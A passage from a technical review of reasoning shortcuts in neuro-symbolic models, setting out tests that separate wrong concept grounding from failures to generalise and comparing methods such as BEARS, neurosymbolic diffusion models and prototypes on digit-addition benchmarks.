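The task order and missing pairs in MNAdd-Shortcut have different effects, though Lorello and colleagues describe them as a single change that makes shortcuts much more likely. The shortcuts exist because training leaves out most of the even pairs and all the mixed ones, and Marconato and colleagues often found the same shortcut in models that learned from all the data at once. The task order matters because it means a model that has learned the right digits can lose them.

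Reuse tests would also suit abductive learning, which trains the extractor by reasoning backwards from the label. For each example, the system searches for the combination of concepts that gives the correct label and is closest to the extractor's current prediction. It then trains the extractor on this combination as if it were correct.

The closest combination may be wrong. Suppose the network reads the pair (3, 2) as (1, 3), which adds up to 4 instead of 5. The system can correct the sum by changing one digit, which gives either (2, 3) or (1, 4), but reaching the true pair would mean changing both. According to the survey, nothing guarantees that this search recovers the true concepts. A subtraction program would catch both errors, since the correct answer is 1 and the two wrong readings give −1 and −3. Such a program is easy to attach because abductive learning works with definite concepts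 and can use any reasoning procedure that handles them.

### What makes a reuse test fair

As with new combinations, every concept in a fair test must have appeared in training. Marconato and colleagues report forward transfer for MNAdd-Seq, where COOL scored 83.2 and DER 44.5. Forward transfer is the accuracy on each new task before the model trains on it, minus the accuracy of an untrained model. It isn't a fair test here because each of the first four steps to a new task introduces two new digits, so the scores mix the reuse of old concepts with guesses about unfamiliar ones. The simplest fix is to use held-out images of the training combinations and change only the question.

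The tester must also avoid using the new task's labels to train the model's weights or choose its settings. Picking the best of many trained models by its score on the new task is a mild form of training on that task. In the continual-learning study, Marconato and colleagues chose the settings by label accuracy on the ordinary validation data.

For the same reason, the tester should attach fixed rules rather than train a new output layer. For example, a fixed AND rule applied to two predicted bits exposes a network that swaps 0 and 1. But a trained layer would learn to answer 1 when both predicted bits are 0, so the score would not show the error.

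Finally, a low score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The most useful baseline is a model with the same architecture, trained directly on the new task with a similar amount of data. If this model also does badly, the new task may be too hard for the architecture, and the frozen extractor's low score is weak evidence of wrong concepts. If it does well, the images contain what the task requires, and its score indicates what label accuracy is achievable. Its concepts may still be wrong, so they are not a reference for good grounding. On MNIST-AddMul, DeepProbLog had a perfect label score on products with a concept score of 37.6.

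The new task should also be about as sensitive to small errors as the old one. A network that reads 98% of digits correctly will add two digits correctly about 96% of the time. If the new task is to add ten digits, the network will read all ten correctly only 82% of the time, even though its grounding has not changed.

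## How can a grounding failure be told from a failure to generalise?

Longer sums can lower a network's score without any change in its grounding, and so can many other features of a new split. A drop in accuracy has four possible causes, which can also occur together:

- The concepts were already wrong in training, and their errors no longer cancel out.
- The concepts were right in training, but the extractor misreads them in new combinations.
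- The new images look different, for example because they come from another camera.
- The inference layer returns wrong labels for new or longer problems, even when the concepts are correct.

A model has a grounding failure only if its concepts were already wrong in training. The distinction matters because the repairs differ. Wrong concepts need concept labels or extra constraints, misread combinations need more varied training scenes, and a faulty inference layer needs better rules.

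### When a correct grounding stops at the edge of the training data

The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues defines reasoning shortcuts to also include a model that grounds every concept correctly on the training support and departs from the intended map only outside it. The survey uses "shortcut predictor" only for a model whose concepts are wrong on the training data itself. Below, "shortcut" has this narrower meaning.

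The XOR task shows how hard it is to distinguish a grounding failure from a failure to generalise using only labels. Suppose a joint extractor trains on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) but never sees (1, 0). As calculated earlier, 32 maps fit the training labels. Sixteen of these give the wrong label for (1, 0). Fourteen of the sixteen also misread at least one training pair, while the other two read all the training pairs correctly and fail only on the new one. A wrong answer on (1, 0) is consistent with any of the sixteen.

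Concept labels for the three training pairs would rule out the 14, but the extractor could still map (1, 0) in any of four ways. This is why the survey describes concept supervision as imperfect. In the worst case, ruling out every wrong map requires labels for every possible combination.

The theoretical guarantees fail for the same reason. Under one theorem, if a task has no definite shortcuts, systems such as DeepProbLog can fit the labels perfectly only with the intended concepts. With a joint extractor, however, every missing combination multiplies the number of possible maps, so the condition cannot hold until training covers every combination. Other theorems limit the average concept error over the training distribution. A combination that never occurs in training doesn't affect that average, so the model can assign it any concepts without exceeding the limit.

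Factorised extractors do better because they apply the same readings to new pairs, but they also depend on the training data. The survey reports a result by Wang and colleagues (2023) for tasks in which repeated concepts, such as 2 + 2 and 3 + 3, always have different labels. Reducing the label error to zero in these tasks should also reduce the concept error to zero, but only if the repeated pairs occur in training. Addition is such a task, but MNIST-Half includes only one repeated pair, 0 + 0, and both of its shortcuts misread three digits out of five with no label error in training.

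### What studies of unseen combinations have found

Combinatorial generalisation is the ability to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations, although *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that the term has no agreed definition. Much of the computer vision research on this ability has examined whether it is stronger in disentangled models, which encode properties such as colour and shape in separate parts of their internal representation.

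Montero and colleagues studied whether disentanglement helps models generalise to new combinations in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) and in later work. According to *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), they found that more disentanglement doesn't necessarily improve performance, though they tested only some kinds of model. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship as unclear and identifies interacting properties as the hard case.

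Researchers also differ in which combinations they withhold. Some leave out only one corner of the space of possible combinations, while others remove a whole range. For example, *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) withheld half of the colours for a single shape in one test.

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested classifiers on combinations of shape and size held out from training, with five to eight such combinations in each of three image collections. Accuracy was often no better than guessing. When the test images were a random sample instead, every model classified them accurately, so the new combinations must have caused the drop. These models had no symbolic rules through which wrong concepts could produce right labels, so accuracy can fall to chance without a reasoning shortcut.

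Shape and size are properties of the same object, so a factorised extractor can't process them separately as it does two digits. The vision results therefore give more reason for caution about street scenes and rendered objects than about digit sums.

Duan, He and colleagues (2025) test decision-making rather than vision in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, which the survey also cites. In a driving simulator, they trained agents in traffic made up entirely of cars or entirely of bicycles, then tested them in mixed traffic. In the strategy game StarCraft, they trained on teams with one type of unit and tested on random mixtures. The performance of MAPPO, a standard method for training several agents together, dropped by 55.2% with five units on each side and by 33.3% with three.

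These agents received the type of each vehicle or unit as input, so misrecognising it can't explain the drop. They had difficulty choosing actions for a new mixture. The closest equivalent in a neuro-symbolic predictor would be a learned inference layer that fails even when given correct concepts. Duan and colleagues did better with a diffusion model, which generates a plan by gradually removing noise. It had almost half as many crashes in mixed traffic, and replacing a single MAPPO agent with it in the five-unit StarCraft game improved the success rate by 23.1%.

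### Using the same images with new rules

Six controls can help to tell a grounding failure from a failure to generalise. Researchers already use error patterns, comparison models and concept annotations. The other three follow from the definitions: scoring the same images under two sets of rules, comparing blind items with exposing ones, and giving the inference layer the true concepts.

Where possible, the simplest control is to score the same images under both the old and new rules. If the images are like those in training, a gap between the two scores can come only from wrong concepts, a fault in the new rules or the chance misreadings mentioned earlier.

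Suppose a driving model has the right concepts but, by chance, independently misses 5% of pedestrians and 5% of red lights. In a scene with both, it fails under the ordinary rule (stop for either) only if it misses both, which happens 0.25% of the time. Under the emergency rule (stop only for pedestrians), it fails whenever it misses the pedestrian, which happens 5% of the time. A gap of a few percentage points is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. A model that swaps the two concepts would fail under the emergency rule in every scene that has only a pedestrian or only a red light.

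### Matching blind items with exposing items

When the combinations have to change, the tester needs a way to measure the effect of novelty alone. Blind items provide one. If exposing items are equally new and equally hard to read, any additional loss on them points to wrong concepts:

loss from novelty = accuracy on training-like items − accuracy on new blind items

loss from grounding = accuracy on new blind items − accuracy on new exposing items

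MNIST-EvenOdd allows an unusually close match between blind and exposing combinations. Its shortcuts shift the even digits by t and the odd digits by s, where at least one shift is above zero. The table pairs the dataset's four blind combinations with four exposing ones.

| New blind pair | Sum under any shortcut | New exposing pair | Sum under a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 8 | 8 | 0 + 2 | 2 + 2t |
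| 2 + 6 | 8 | 6 + 8 | 14 − 2t |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 + 3 | 4 + 2s |
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 5 + 7 | 12 − 2s |

Both sets use each of the same eight digits once, and neither combines an even digit with an odd one. A model that follows a shortcut exactly scores 100% on the blind pairs. On the exposing pairs, it scores 0% if both shifts are above zero and 50% if only one is.

Every blind pair adds up to 8, which is a weakness because a model that always answered "8" would also get them all right. That model would fail the training-like items, whose sums are 6, 10 and 12. A learned label network might produce some of these new sums more easily than others, so the comparison is safest with a fixed addition rule.

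The tester should also compare results pair by pair. A thousand images of 0 + 2 still test only one new combination, and the network may do poorly on that pair for a reason unrelated to grounding. Testing more pairs reduces the risk of mistaking such a problem for a grounding failure.

Finally, a test item is blind only to particular shortcuts, so the tester must first list the possible ones, for instance with a solver. The method works best with factorised extractors. A joint extractor can read an unseen pair in any way, so a model that learned a shortcut in training may answer wrongly even on a pair listed as blind.

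### Checking whether the errors fit a shortcut

A model that follows a shortcut should give specific wrong answers as well as score lower. The results in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) allow a close check of these predictions, with each model run ten times on MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd. The table compares the average accuracies, in percent, with those of a model that follows a shortcut exactly. For MNIST-EvenOdd, the shortcut scores assume two different positive shifts.

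| Model | Concepts, ordinary test | Concepts, unseen pairs | Labels, ordinary test | Labels, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST-Half** | | | | |
| Exact shortcut | 42.86 | 38.89 | 100 | 5.56 |
| DeepProbLog | 42.76 | 38.97 | 98.24 | 5.81 |
| Semantic loss | 42.88 | 38.92 | 99.62 | 0.48 |
| **MNIST-EvenOdd** | | | | |
| Exact shortcut | 0 | 0 | 100 | 9.52 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.40 | 7.50 | 70.77 | 7.29 |
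| Semantic loss | 0.33 | 7.07 | 97.38 | 0.05 |

On MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog matches the prediction almost perfectly, and there is no sign that new combinations caused additional misreadings.

The model trained with the semantic loss has nearly the same concept accuracy but gets far fewer labels right, which suggests that the fault is in its learned label network rather than its extractor. *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* (2022) mentions one proposed explanation for such failures, which is that nothing in training pushes the network to raise the score of an output that no training example required.

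The MNIST-EvenOdd results are harder to interpret. Both models misclassified nearly every digit in the ordinary test, so their concepts were clearly wrong from the start. If a network classifies each digit the same way in every pair, its concept accuracy can change only because some digits become more common. That effect could raise concept accuracy from 0.33% to about 0.6% at most, far below the observed 7.07%, so the networks must have classified some digits differently in the new pairs. The concept scores therefore show that DeepProbLog was not simply following the shortcut, even though its label accuracy of 7.29% looks close to the predicted 9.52%.

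The architecture may explain this. In the study that introduced MNIST-Half, Marconato and colleagues write that the same network extracts both digits, but their architecture table lists an encoder that takes a single 28 by 56 pixel image containing both. Such an encoder can let one digit affect its prediction for the other. Van Krieken and colleagues say they used the same architectures as earlier work.

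Failures to generalise can have their own pattern. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) describes a robot told to put a wine bottle on the stove. It had been trained to pick up the bottle and to place other objects on the stove, but never to put the bottle there. The robot picked up the bottle and put it on the rack, a task it had practised.

A digit network might fall back on familiar pairs in the same way. On MNIST-Half, a network with correct concepts that mistakes every new pair for a training pair can answer only 0, 1, 5 or 6. Both shortcuts give answers outside this set for 0 + 2, 0 + 4, 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 1 + 4 and 3 + 3, so these six pairs can distinguish a shortcut from this failure to generalise. The pair 4 + 4 is less useful, because an answer of 6 could come from a shortcut or from mistaking the pair for 2 + 4.

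When there are many possible shortcuts, one may fit the errors by luck. To guard against this, the tester can choose the best-fitting shortcut using half of the new pairs, then check how many of the model's wrong answers it predicts on the other half.

### Giving the inference layer the true concepts

To test the inference layer alone, the tester replaces the extractor's output with the true concepts. Any wrong label must then come from the rules, the code or a learned label network. A model can pass this test even if its extractor is wrong, but if it fails, wrong concepts can't be the only cause of the poor original score.

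The rsbench puzzle about patterns of colours and shapes shows why this is worth doing. The concept bottleneck model had the best concept F1 of the five models tested, 0.59, but the worst label F1, 0.36. DeepProbLog scored 0.25 on concepts and 0.87 on labels. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the bottleneck model's low label score to its final linear layer, which they consider too simple to compute the label from the concepts. If they are right, the model would still predict labels poorly if its concepts were perfect.

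Ground-truth concepts are certain, but an extractor returns probabilities, and systems differ in how they handle them. The tester should therefore also run the rules on the extractor's most probable concepts, treating them as certain. If this changes many predicted labels, the way the system handles uncertainty is part of the problem.

Accuracy can fall on longer problems because there are more symbols to misread. Van Krieken and colleagues compare systems on adding two multi-digit numbers, a task that they say has no shortcuts. One of them, DeepSoftLog, scored 93.5% with four-digit numbers and 77.1% with 15-digit numbers. Small reading errors are enough to explain the drop. If the errors are independent, 93.5% over the eight digits in two four-digit numbers implies about 99.2% accuracy per digit, which would give 77.7% over 30 digits.

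Another system, Scallop, scored 90.88% on the four-digit numbers but timed out on the 15-digit ones. It failed because the computation took too long, not because it misread the digits. The true-concept test can reveal such a limit if its problems are as long as the new ones.

### Comparing with other models

A model trained with concept labels shows roughly how hard a split is when the concepts are right. Its architecture, inference layer and training images should match those of the model under test. Any drop in its score comes mainly from new combinations, a new appearance or faulty inference. If the score of the model under test, which is trained only on task labels, drops much further, wrong concepts are a likely reason for the difference.

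The comparison isn't exact, because concept labels can also teach the network to recognise objects more reliably, which would help it on new combinations. Partial labels make the comparison even less exact. The concept bottleneck model in rsbench is only partly supervised and also lacks fixed rules, so it can't show how hard a split is.

A second comparison uses a factorised extractor, which reads each digit without seeing its partner. If its accuracy also drops, the new pairings can't have made it misread the digits, so the cause must be wrong concepts, a change in the digits' appearance or the inference layer. If its accuracy stays high while a joint extractor's falls, the joint extractor may have misread new combinations or learned a shortcut that factorisation removes, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

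This comparison also requires a reliable way to separate the objects. For a version of the colour-and-shape puzzle, Marconato and colleagues used bounding boxes to cut out each object, after finding that models struggled with whole figures. They could not process the concepts separately this way for BDD-OIA.

### Annotating a small sample

The most direct way to tell them apart is to check the model's concepts on two small samples, one with training combinations and one with new combinations. Low concept accuracy on the training combinations shows that the concepts were already wrong before the test, which is a grounding failure. If accuracy is high on the training combinations but low on the new ones, this indicates a failure to generalise. If accuracy is high on both but the predicted labels are wrong, the tester should examine the inference layer.

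The samples can be small because a network that has learned a shortcut usually misreads the same concept repeatedly. If the tester checks 30 images of one digit, a network that misreads 10% of such images has only about a 4% chance of getting all 30 right. Ten digits would require about 300 images in each sample, far less work than labelling a training set.

The tester should report accuracy for each concept separately. On MNIST-Half, overall concept accuracy fell by four points because the mix of digits changed. A confusion matrix, which shows how often the model predicts each concept for each true concept, would avoid this problem and reveal the shortcut. The concept collapse score is less informative here, because a model that swaps 0 and 1 still uses both values and gets a perfect score.

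If no annotations are available, Marconato and colleagues suggest in their survey training several models and comparing their concepts. When a task has no shortcuts, all models that fit the labels perfectly must agree on the training combinations. If they disagree on those combinations, it is a sign that more than one grounding is possible. If they disagree only on new combinations, this suggests that the models generalise differently.

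Agreement between models is weaker evidence, since they may all have learned the same shortcut. Marconato and colleagues saw this tendency in BEARS, their method for training a varied group of models, when they gave too little weight to the terms that make the models differ.

### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose a tester trains three models on MNIST-EvenOdd and tests them on the matched pairs above. The fixed addition rule passes the true-concept test and all the images come from the same source, so faulty inference and changes in image appearance are unlikely causes of any errors. The scores below are invented for illustration.

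| Model (invented) | Training-like items | New blind items | New exposing items | Loss from novelty | Loss from grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 97% | 2% | 1 point | 95 points |
| B | 98% | 61% | 60% | 37 points | 1 point |
| C | 98% | 80% | 41% | 18 points | 39 points |

Model A has almost certainly learned a shortcut with both shifts above zero. It does well on new pairs only when its errors cancel out. Its answers should confirm this. With t = 2, for example, it would give 6 for 0 + 2 and 10 for 6 + 8.

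Model B loses the same amount on both sets, which suggests that it misclassifies digits in new combinations. If it has a joint extractor, it might also output the two digits in the wrong order, but neither set would expose that error because addition gives the same result either way. If an annotated sample shows that it classifies 99% of digits correctly in training pairs and 78% in new ones, then its concepts were right in training. The misclassified digits would also explain its score on both sets, since 0.78 × 0.78 is about 0.61.

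Model C seems to have two problems. Its accuracy drops 18 points on new combinations, and it then gets only about half as many exposing items right as blind ones. A shortcut that affects only the even digits or only the odd ones would cause the second problem. If the model scores 2% on the exposing pairs of even digits and 80% on those of odd digits, it has probably grounded the odd digits correctly and the even ones wrongly, while also reading new pairs less accurately.

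### Hard tests that reveal nothing, and easy passes

A difficult split may reveal nothing about grounding. If a tester showed these models blurred images of the four blind pairs, all three might score 50%. The drop would come from trouble reading blurred digits, because every listed shortcut gives the correct sum on those pairs.

A very low score on the blind items also makes the comparison less useful. If a model gets only 5% of them right, its score on the exposing items can't be more than five points lower, even if every concept is wrong. The tester then needs easier images or a concept sample.

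Conversely, a high score does not prove that a model has learned the correct concepts. On a test such as four-bit parity, the shortcut gives the right answer to every item, so the test cannot detect it. A high score is evidence only against shortcuts that would have given a wrong answer to at least one test item.

### Reading the scores together

The table assumes that the model scores well on an ordinary held-out test. "Familiar" means that the combination occurred in training.

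| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| High on new blind items, low on exposing items, with the wrong answers a shortcut predicts | Concepts already wrong in training | Several shortcuts may predict the same answers |
| Equally low on new blind and exposing items; concepts right in familiar combinations but wrong in new ones | Misreading of new combinations | A new image source could have the same effect |
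| Equally low on new blind and exposing items; concepts wrong in familiar combinations too | A shortcut that the blind and exposing items don't separate, or one that changes in new combinations | How much of the loss comes from the shortcut and how much from novelty |
| Lower on new blind items, and lower still on exposing items | Both wrong concepts and misreading | The size of each effect depends on how well the items match |
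| Low even on familiar combinations when the images come from the new source | Different appearance | The model may also have a shortcut that these items can't expose |
| Wrong labels even with the true concepts | Faulty inference layer | The extractor may also be wrong, so the tester must repeat the test after the repair |
| Right labels with the true concepts and high concept accuracy, but low scores on long problems | Small reading errors that add up, or poor handling of uncertainty | Treating the most probable concepts as certain can help to separate the two |
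| Drop with a joint extractor but not with a factorised one | Misreading of new combinations, or a shortcut that factorisation removes | Only a check of the joint extractor's concepts on familiar combinations can separate the two |
| High on every set | Correct concepts, or a shortcut to which every item is blind | The tester must look for shortcuts that fit both the training data and the test |

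## Do methods meant to fix grounding pass these tests?

Some methods try to correct a wrong grounding, usually with a few concept labels or extra knowledge. Others leave the ambiguity and try to lower the model's confidence in concepts that the training data don't determine. An exposing split can test both kinds of method, but the criterion for success is different for each.

MNIST-Half shows the difference because only three maps fit its training sums: the correct one and two shortcuts. The three maps give three different sums on 17 of the 18 new ordered pairs, and all give 2 on the remaining pair, 1 + 1. The table shows how three ideal models would perform if every new pair were equally common.

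| Ideal model | Digits right, new pairs | Sums right, new pairs | Confidence on the 17 exposing pairs | Confidence on 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one shortcut | 38.9% | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Gives each of the three maps a probability of one third | 59.3% | 37.0% | 33% | 100% |
| Follows the correct map | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The accuracies in the middle row assume that the model chooses at random among equally probable answers.

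A method that claims to correct the grounding should come close to the last row. A method that only signals uncertainty should come close to the middle row, and its confidence matters more than its accuracy. If a system declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 90%, the model in the middle row would answer only the 1 + 1 items and get them right, while the shortcut model would answer everything and get 94% wrong. Confidence on 1 + 1 should also be high, because a model that has low confidence on every new pair may only be responding to unfamiliar input.

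### What to report besides label accuracy

Testers should report concept accuracy or F1 separately for familiar and new combinations. Two other scores are common in this literature, but either can be misleading on its own.

Concept collapse is the share of concept values that a model never predicts (1 − p/m, where the model predicts p of the m values). It detects shortcuts that merge concept values but not those that swap them. Two MNIST-EvenOdd shortcuts misclassify every digit. Collapse is 0.7 for the one that predicts only 2, 4 and 6, but 0 for the one with both shifts equal to 5, because it swaps digits in pairs and so still predicts all ten.

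The other score is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. A bin of digits with 95% average confidence and 40% accuracy has a gap of 55 percentage points.

A model can have a low calibration error without having learned good concepts. One that gave each of five digits a probability of 20% and then guessed would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would be unable to tell the digits apart. Calibration is informative about grounding only if the model also gets the familiar labels right.

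### Why most extractors can't express the doubt

Most neuro-symbolic predictors estimate a probability for each concept separately and multiply the results, which treats the concepts as independent given the input. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model can rarely divide its probability among several shortcuts and still get the labels right.

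The XOR task shows why. Suppose the two digits differ, and let p and q be the probabilities that the model gives to "the first digit is 1" and "the second digit is 1". The probability of the wrong label is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This is zero only if one of p and q is 1 and the other is 0, so to fit perfectly, the model must be completely confident in one of the two readings. If it set both p and q to 0.5, it would give the wrong label a probability of 0.5.

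The driving task has the same problem. If an independent extractor can't distinguish a pedestrian from a red light and assigns each a 50% probability, it also assigns 25% to a scene with neither, so the rule assigns 25% to "go".

In general, an independent extractor can represent every blend of a set of maps if and only if, for each true combination, the maps predict between them either one combination or two that differ in a single concept. A rule that ignores the second concept would allow this, since uncertainty about that concept could never affect the label. Van Krieken and colleagues note that such rules have little practical use.

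An independent model trained on XOR 20 times learned the labels every time, but in 11 runs it read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. A network with one output for each of the four digit pairs can represent uncertainty, but it needs a loss that rewards uncertainty. When trained to spread its probability evenly over all pairs consistent with the label, this network kept a label accuracy of 99.7% and had a concept calibration error of 6.6%, compared with 55.0% for the independent model. The new loss also reduced the independent model's calibration error to 28.7%, but its label accuracy dropped to 51.5%.

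This kind of loss can make a network uncertain when it shouldn't be. In a second task, the label is false only if both digits are 1, and the full training data determine both digits. One network predicts the first digit, then uses that prediction to predict the second. It read 99.9% of digits correctly with an ordinary loss, but 88.8% with the new one. The new loss is computed from one label at a time, so it spreads probability over pairs that other training examples rule out.

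These experiments test only familiar combinations. The AND rule from the earlier two-bit example would be a suitable test for exposing wrong grounding. A model that is properly unsure about the swap should give each label a 50% probability for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and be certain of the label for the two mixed pairs.

### Ensembles that disagree

BEARS, the 2024 method that came with MNIST-Half, avoids the problem by averaging several independent extractors. If one extractor labels an XOR pair (0, 1) and another labels it (1, 0), their average assigns 50% probability to each of those labels and 0% to (0, 0) and (1, 1).

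This works only if the ensemble's members learn different shortcuts, so Marconato and colleagues train them one at a time. The training objective rewards each new member for correct labels and for concept predictions that differ from the ensemble's average so far. The researchers used five members for the digit tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA.

On the new pairs of MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's concept calibration error from 0.87 to 0.38 and its label calibration error from 0.92 to 0.39. An ordinary ensemble, which does not push its members towards different concepts, reduced the concept error only to 0.77. With the semantic loss, BEARS reduced the concept error by as much but the label error by less, from 0.95 to 0.75.

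The baseline calibration errors are higher than the formula should allow. DeepProbLog read 43% of digits correctly in the ordinary test, so full confidence in every reading would give an error of about 0.57, but the reported error is 0.69. Low confidence in the correct digits could raise the error, but the model's near-certainty about the sums rules that out. The figures are therefore safer to use for ranking methods than to read as literal gaps between confidence and accuracy.

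BEARS did not correct the grounding, but it aims only to flag unreliable concepts. In a later comparison by van Krieken and colleagues, adding it to DeepProbLog changed digit accuracy on the new pairs from 39.0% to 39.5% and sum accuracy from 5.8% to 6.3%.

However, some of the ensemble's uncertainty was unwarranted. Marconato and colleagues count it as a success that the ensemble was uncertain about every digit except 0. But the sums 0 + 0 and 0 + 1 also determine the digit 1, as they acknowledge in their appendix, so a model that used this information would be confident about 1 as well. Scoring the 1 + 1 items separately would show how much this matters.

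A model's uncertainty about its concepts can also help correct them. In a puzzle about coloured shapes, the researchers began with concept labels for ten red squares, then repeatedly requested labels for the ten objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. It levelled off at around 75% when they chose objects at random or used DeepProbLog's own uncertainty. A tester could run an exposing split before and after this labelling to check that the model is uncertain at first and correct afterwards.

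### Diffusion models that link the concepts

Neurosymbolic diffusion models express dependence between concepts with one network instead of an ensemble. To make a prediction, the model works in steps:

1. It starts with every concept hidden.
2. It predicts the hidden concepts from the image and reveals one of them.
3. It predicts the remaining concepts again, now taking the revealed one into account, and continues until none are hidden.
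4. It applies the rules to the result. After many such samples, it returns the most frequent label.

For an XOR pair with different digits, the first digit revealed can be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is then always the opposite. The model still treats concepts as independent within each step, which keeps the computation manageable, but concepts revealed at different steps can depend on each other.

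In training, the model samples concepts that fit the label, hides some and learns to restore them. It also learns to predict the correct label, and an entropy term rewards variety. Van Krieken and colleagues tested two versions of this term. The unconditional version rewards variety among all concept combinations, and the conditional version rewards it only among those that fit the label.

The table gives their results in percent, averaged over ten runs. "Familiar" pairs occurred in training.

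| Model | Digits right, familiar | Digits right, new | Sums right, new | Digit ECE, familiar | Digit ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST-Half** | | | | | |
| DeepProbLog | 42.8 | 39.0 | 5.8 | 69.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepProbLog with BEARS | 43.3 | 39.5 | 6.3 | 36.8 | 37.9 |
| Diffusion, unconditional | 79.4 | 57.2 | 10.9 | 37.9 | 32.8 |
| Diffusion, conditional | 71.2 | 61.8 | 28.3 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
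| **MNIST-EvenOdd** | | | | | |
| DeepProbLog | 0.4 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 81.0 | 85.4 |
| DeepProbLog with BEARS | 0.5 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 28.8 | 26.8 |
| Diffusion, unconditional | 0.4 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Diffusion, conditional | 20.3 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 |

On MNIST-Half, the conditional version is the best of the four on new pairs. Its accuracy there is close to that of the ideal doubtful model, which would get 59% of digits and 37% of sums right by choosing at random among the three maps. The improvement over DeepProbLog could therefore come mostly from spreading probability well, without correcting the grounding.

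The unconditional version seems to have the additional problem of failing to generalise. Its digit accuracy falls from 79.4% to 57.2%, but the change in digit frequencies could lower it only to about 68%, so it must have read some digits less accurately in new pairs than in familiar ones.

That problem looks much worse on MNIST-EvenOdd, where both versions scored at least 97% on familiar sums and almost exactly zero on new ones. Wrong grounding alone can't explain a score that low, because every shortcut gives the correct sum for the four blind pairs. A model that followed any shortcut, or a mix of them, should get at least 9.5% right.

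One possible explanation is that the models learned which digits go together in training, since a network that can link concepts can also learn links that hold only in the training data. Such a model could answer each new pair with a sum that one of its two digits had in training. For 5 + 7 it would answer 6 or 10, because 5 appeared only in 1 + 5 and 7 only in 3 + 7. This strategy would get all 84 new pairs wrong and score exactly zero. Scoring the blind pairs separately would test this explanation.

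The conditional version is still much better calibrated than the others on both datasets. However, the published calibration error on new pairs is the same for both datasets (11.17 ± 1.35), which may be a copying mistake.

### One labelled example per concept

Prototype methods supply the missing information directly. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) label a few examples of each concept and train a network that maps images to points in space. A concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples. The model classifies a new image by its distance to each prototype, so the labelled examples keep influencing the model as it learns from unlabelled images and the rules.

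For MNIST-EvenOdd and Kand-Logic, the rsbench puzzle about patterns of colours and shapes, they labelled one image per concept. For BDD-OIA, they labelled 126 images with all 21 concepts. The table compares their concept F1 scores for DeepProbLog with and without prototypes. The middle row uses an ordinary network first trained on the labelled examples, plus more than 150 altered copies for the first two tasks.

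| Model | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| With pretraining on the labelled examples | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| With prototypes | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

Prototypes made a large difference on MNIST-EvenOdd, where they also reduced concept collapse from 0.67 to 0. On Kand-Logic, most of the gain came from the labels, since pretraining alone raised the score to 0.91. The score with prototypes on this dataset fell to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 0.42 when two had none.

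The scores compare predictions with the true concepts, so the improvement in grounding is real. But the main results don't list the combinations in the test images or include a separate score for new combinations, so it is safest to treat the scores as in-distribution.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* partly fills this gap by rerunning the prototype method with the semantic loss on 960 pairs of one even and one odd digit, none of which occurred in training. Over ten runs, the method got 85.4% of digits and 73.8% of sums right. Sum accuracy had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which the paper attributes to some runs learning shortcuts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% digit accuracy with the same loss, so either the new pairs are harder or the rerun differed in other ways.

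The paper's own method, Soft-PNet, did better on the same test, reading 96.4% of digits and 93.0% of sums correctly. Misread digits could account for the remaining errors, since two independent readings at 96.4% accuracy would give about 93% of sums correctly. For each training pair, Soft-PNet keeps up to 20 digit pairs with the correct sum, ranks them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network on the best match. A network trained with a similar search but no prototypes read only 27% of digits and 5% of sums correctly.

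This is the strongest result for a correction method on new combinations, but it comes from an easy case, with clean digits that the network reads one at a time. Mixed pairs are a good test because they exclude the four blind pairs, although the shortcut with both shifts equal to 5 would still get 52% of the sums right. Reporting digit accuracy as well shows whether the network learned that shortcut.

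The paper's other two tests, on small Sudoku boards and Kand-Logic, use familiar kinds of data. On Sudoku, removing the prototypes reduced the F1 score for valid and invalid boards from 88.5 to 32.0. The paper calls this the most damaging change, but keeping only one candidate solution instead of many reduced the score to 2.7. Both the prototypes and the multiple candidate solutions seem necessary.

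### Extra knowledge in place of labels

In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) add an ontology, a formal description of which concepts normally occur together. It might state, for example, that a traffic light is not red and green at once. Their method multiplies the weight of each concept combination by e^(−βE), where E measures how badly the combination violates the ontology and β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlikely combinations remain possible, so one mistaken statement in the ontology doesn't rule out the correct combination.

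In the digit addition task, the smaller digit always came first, and the model was given this ordering rule. Concept F1 rose from about 0.21 to 0.50. When the method also used the rule and its predicted sum to choose the final digits, F1 reached 0.92. That score measures the whole system, so 0.50 would be the better guide to how the extractor would perform on a new task without the ordering rule.

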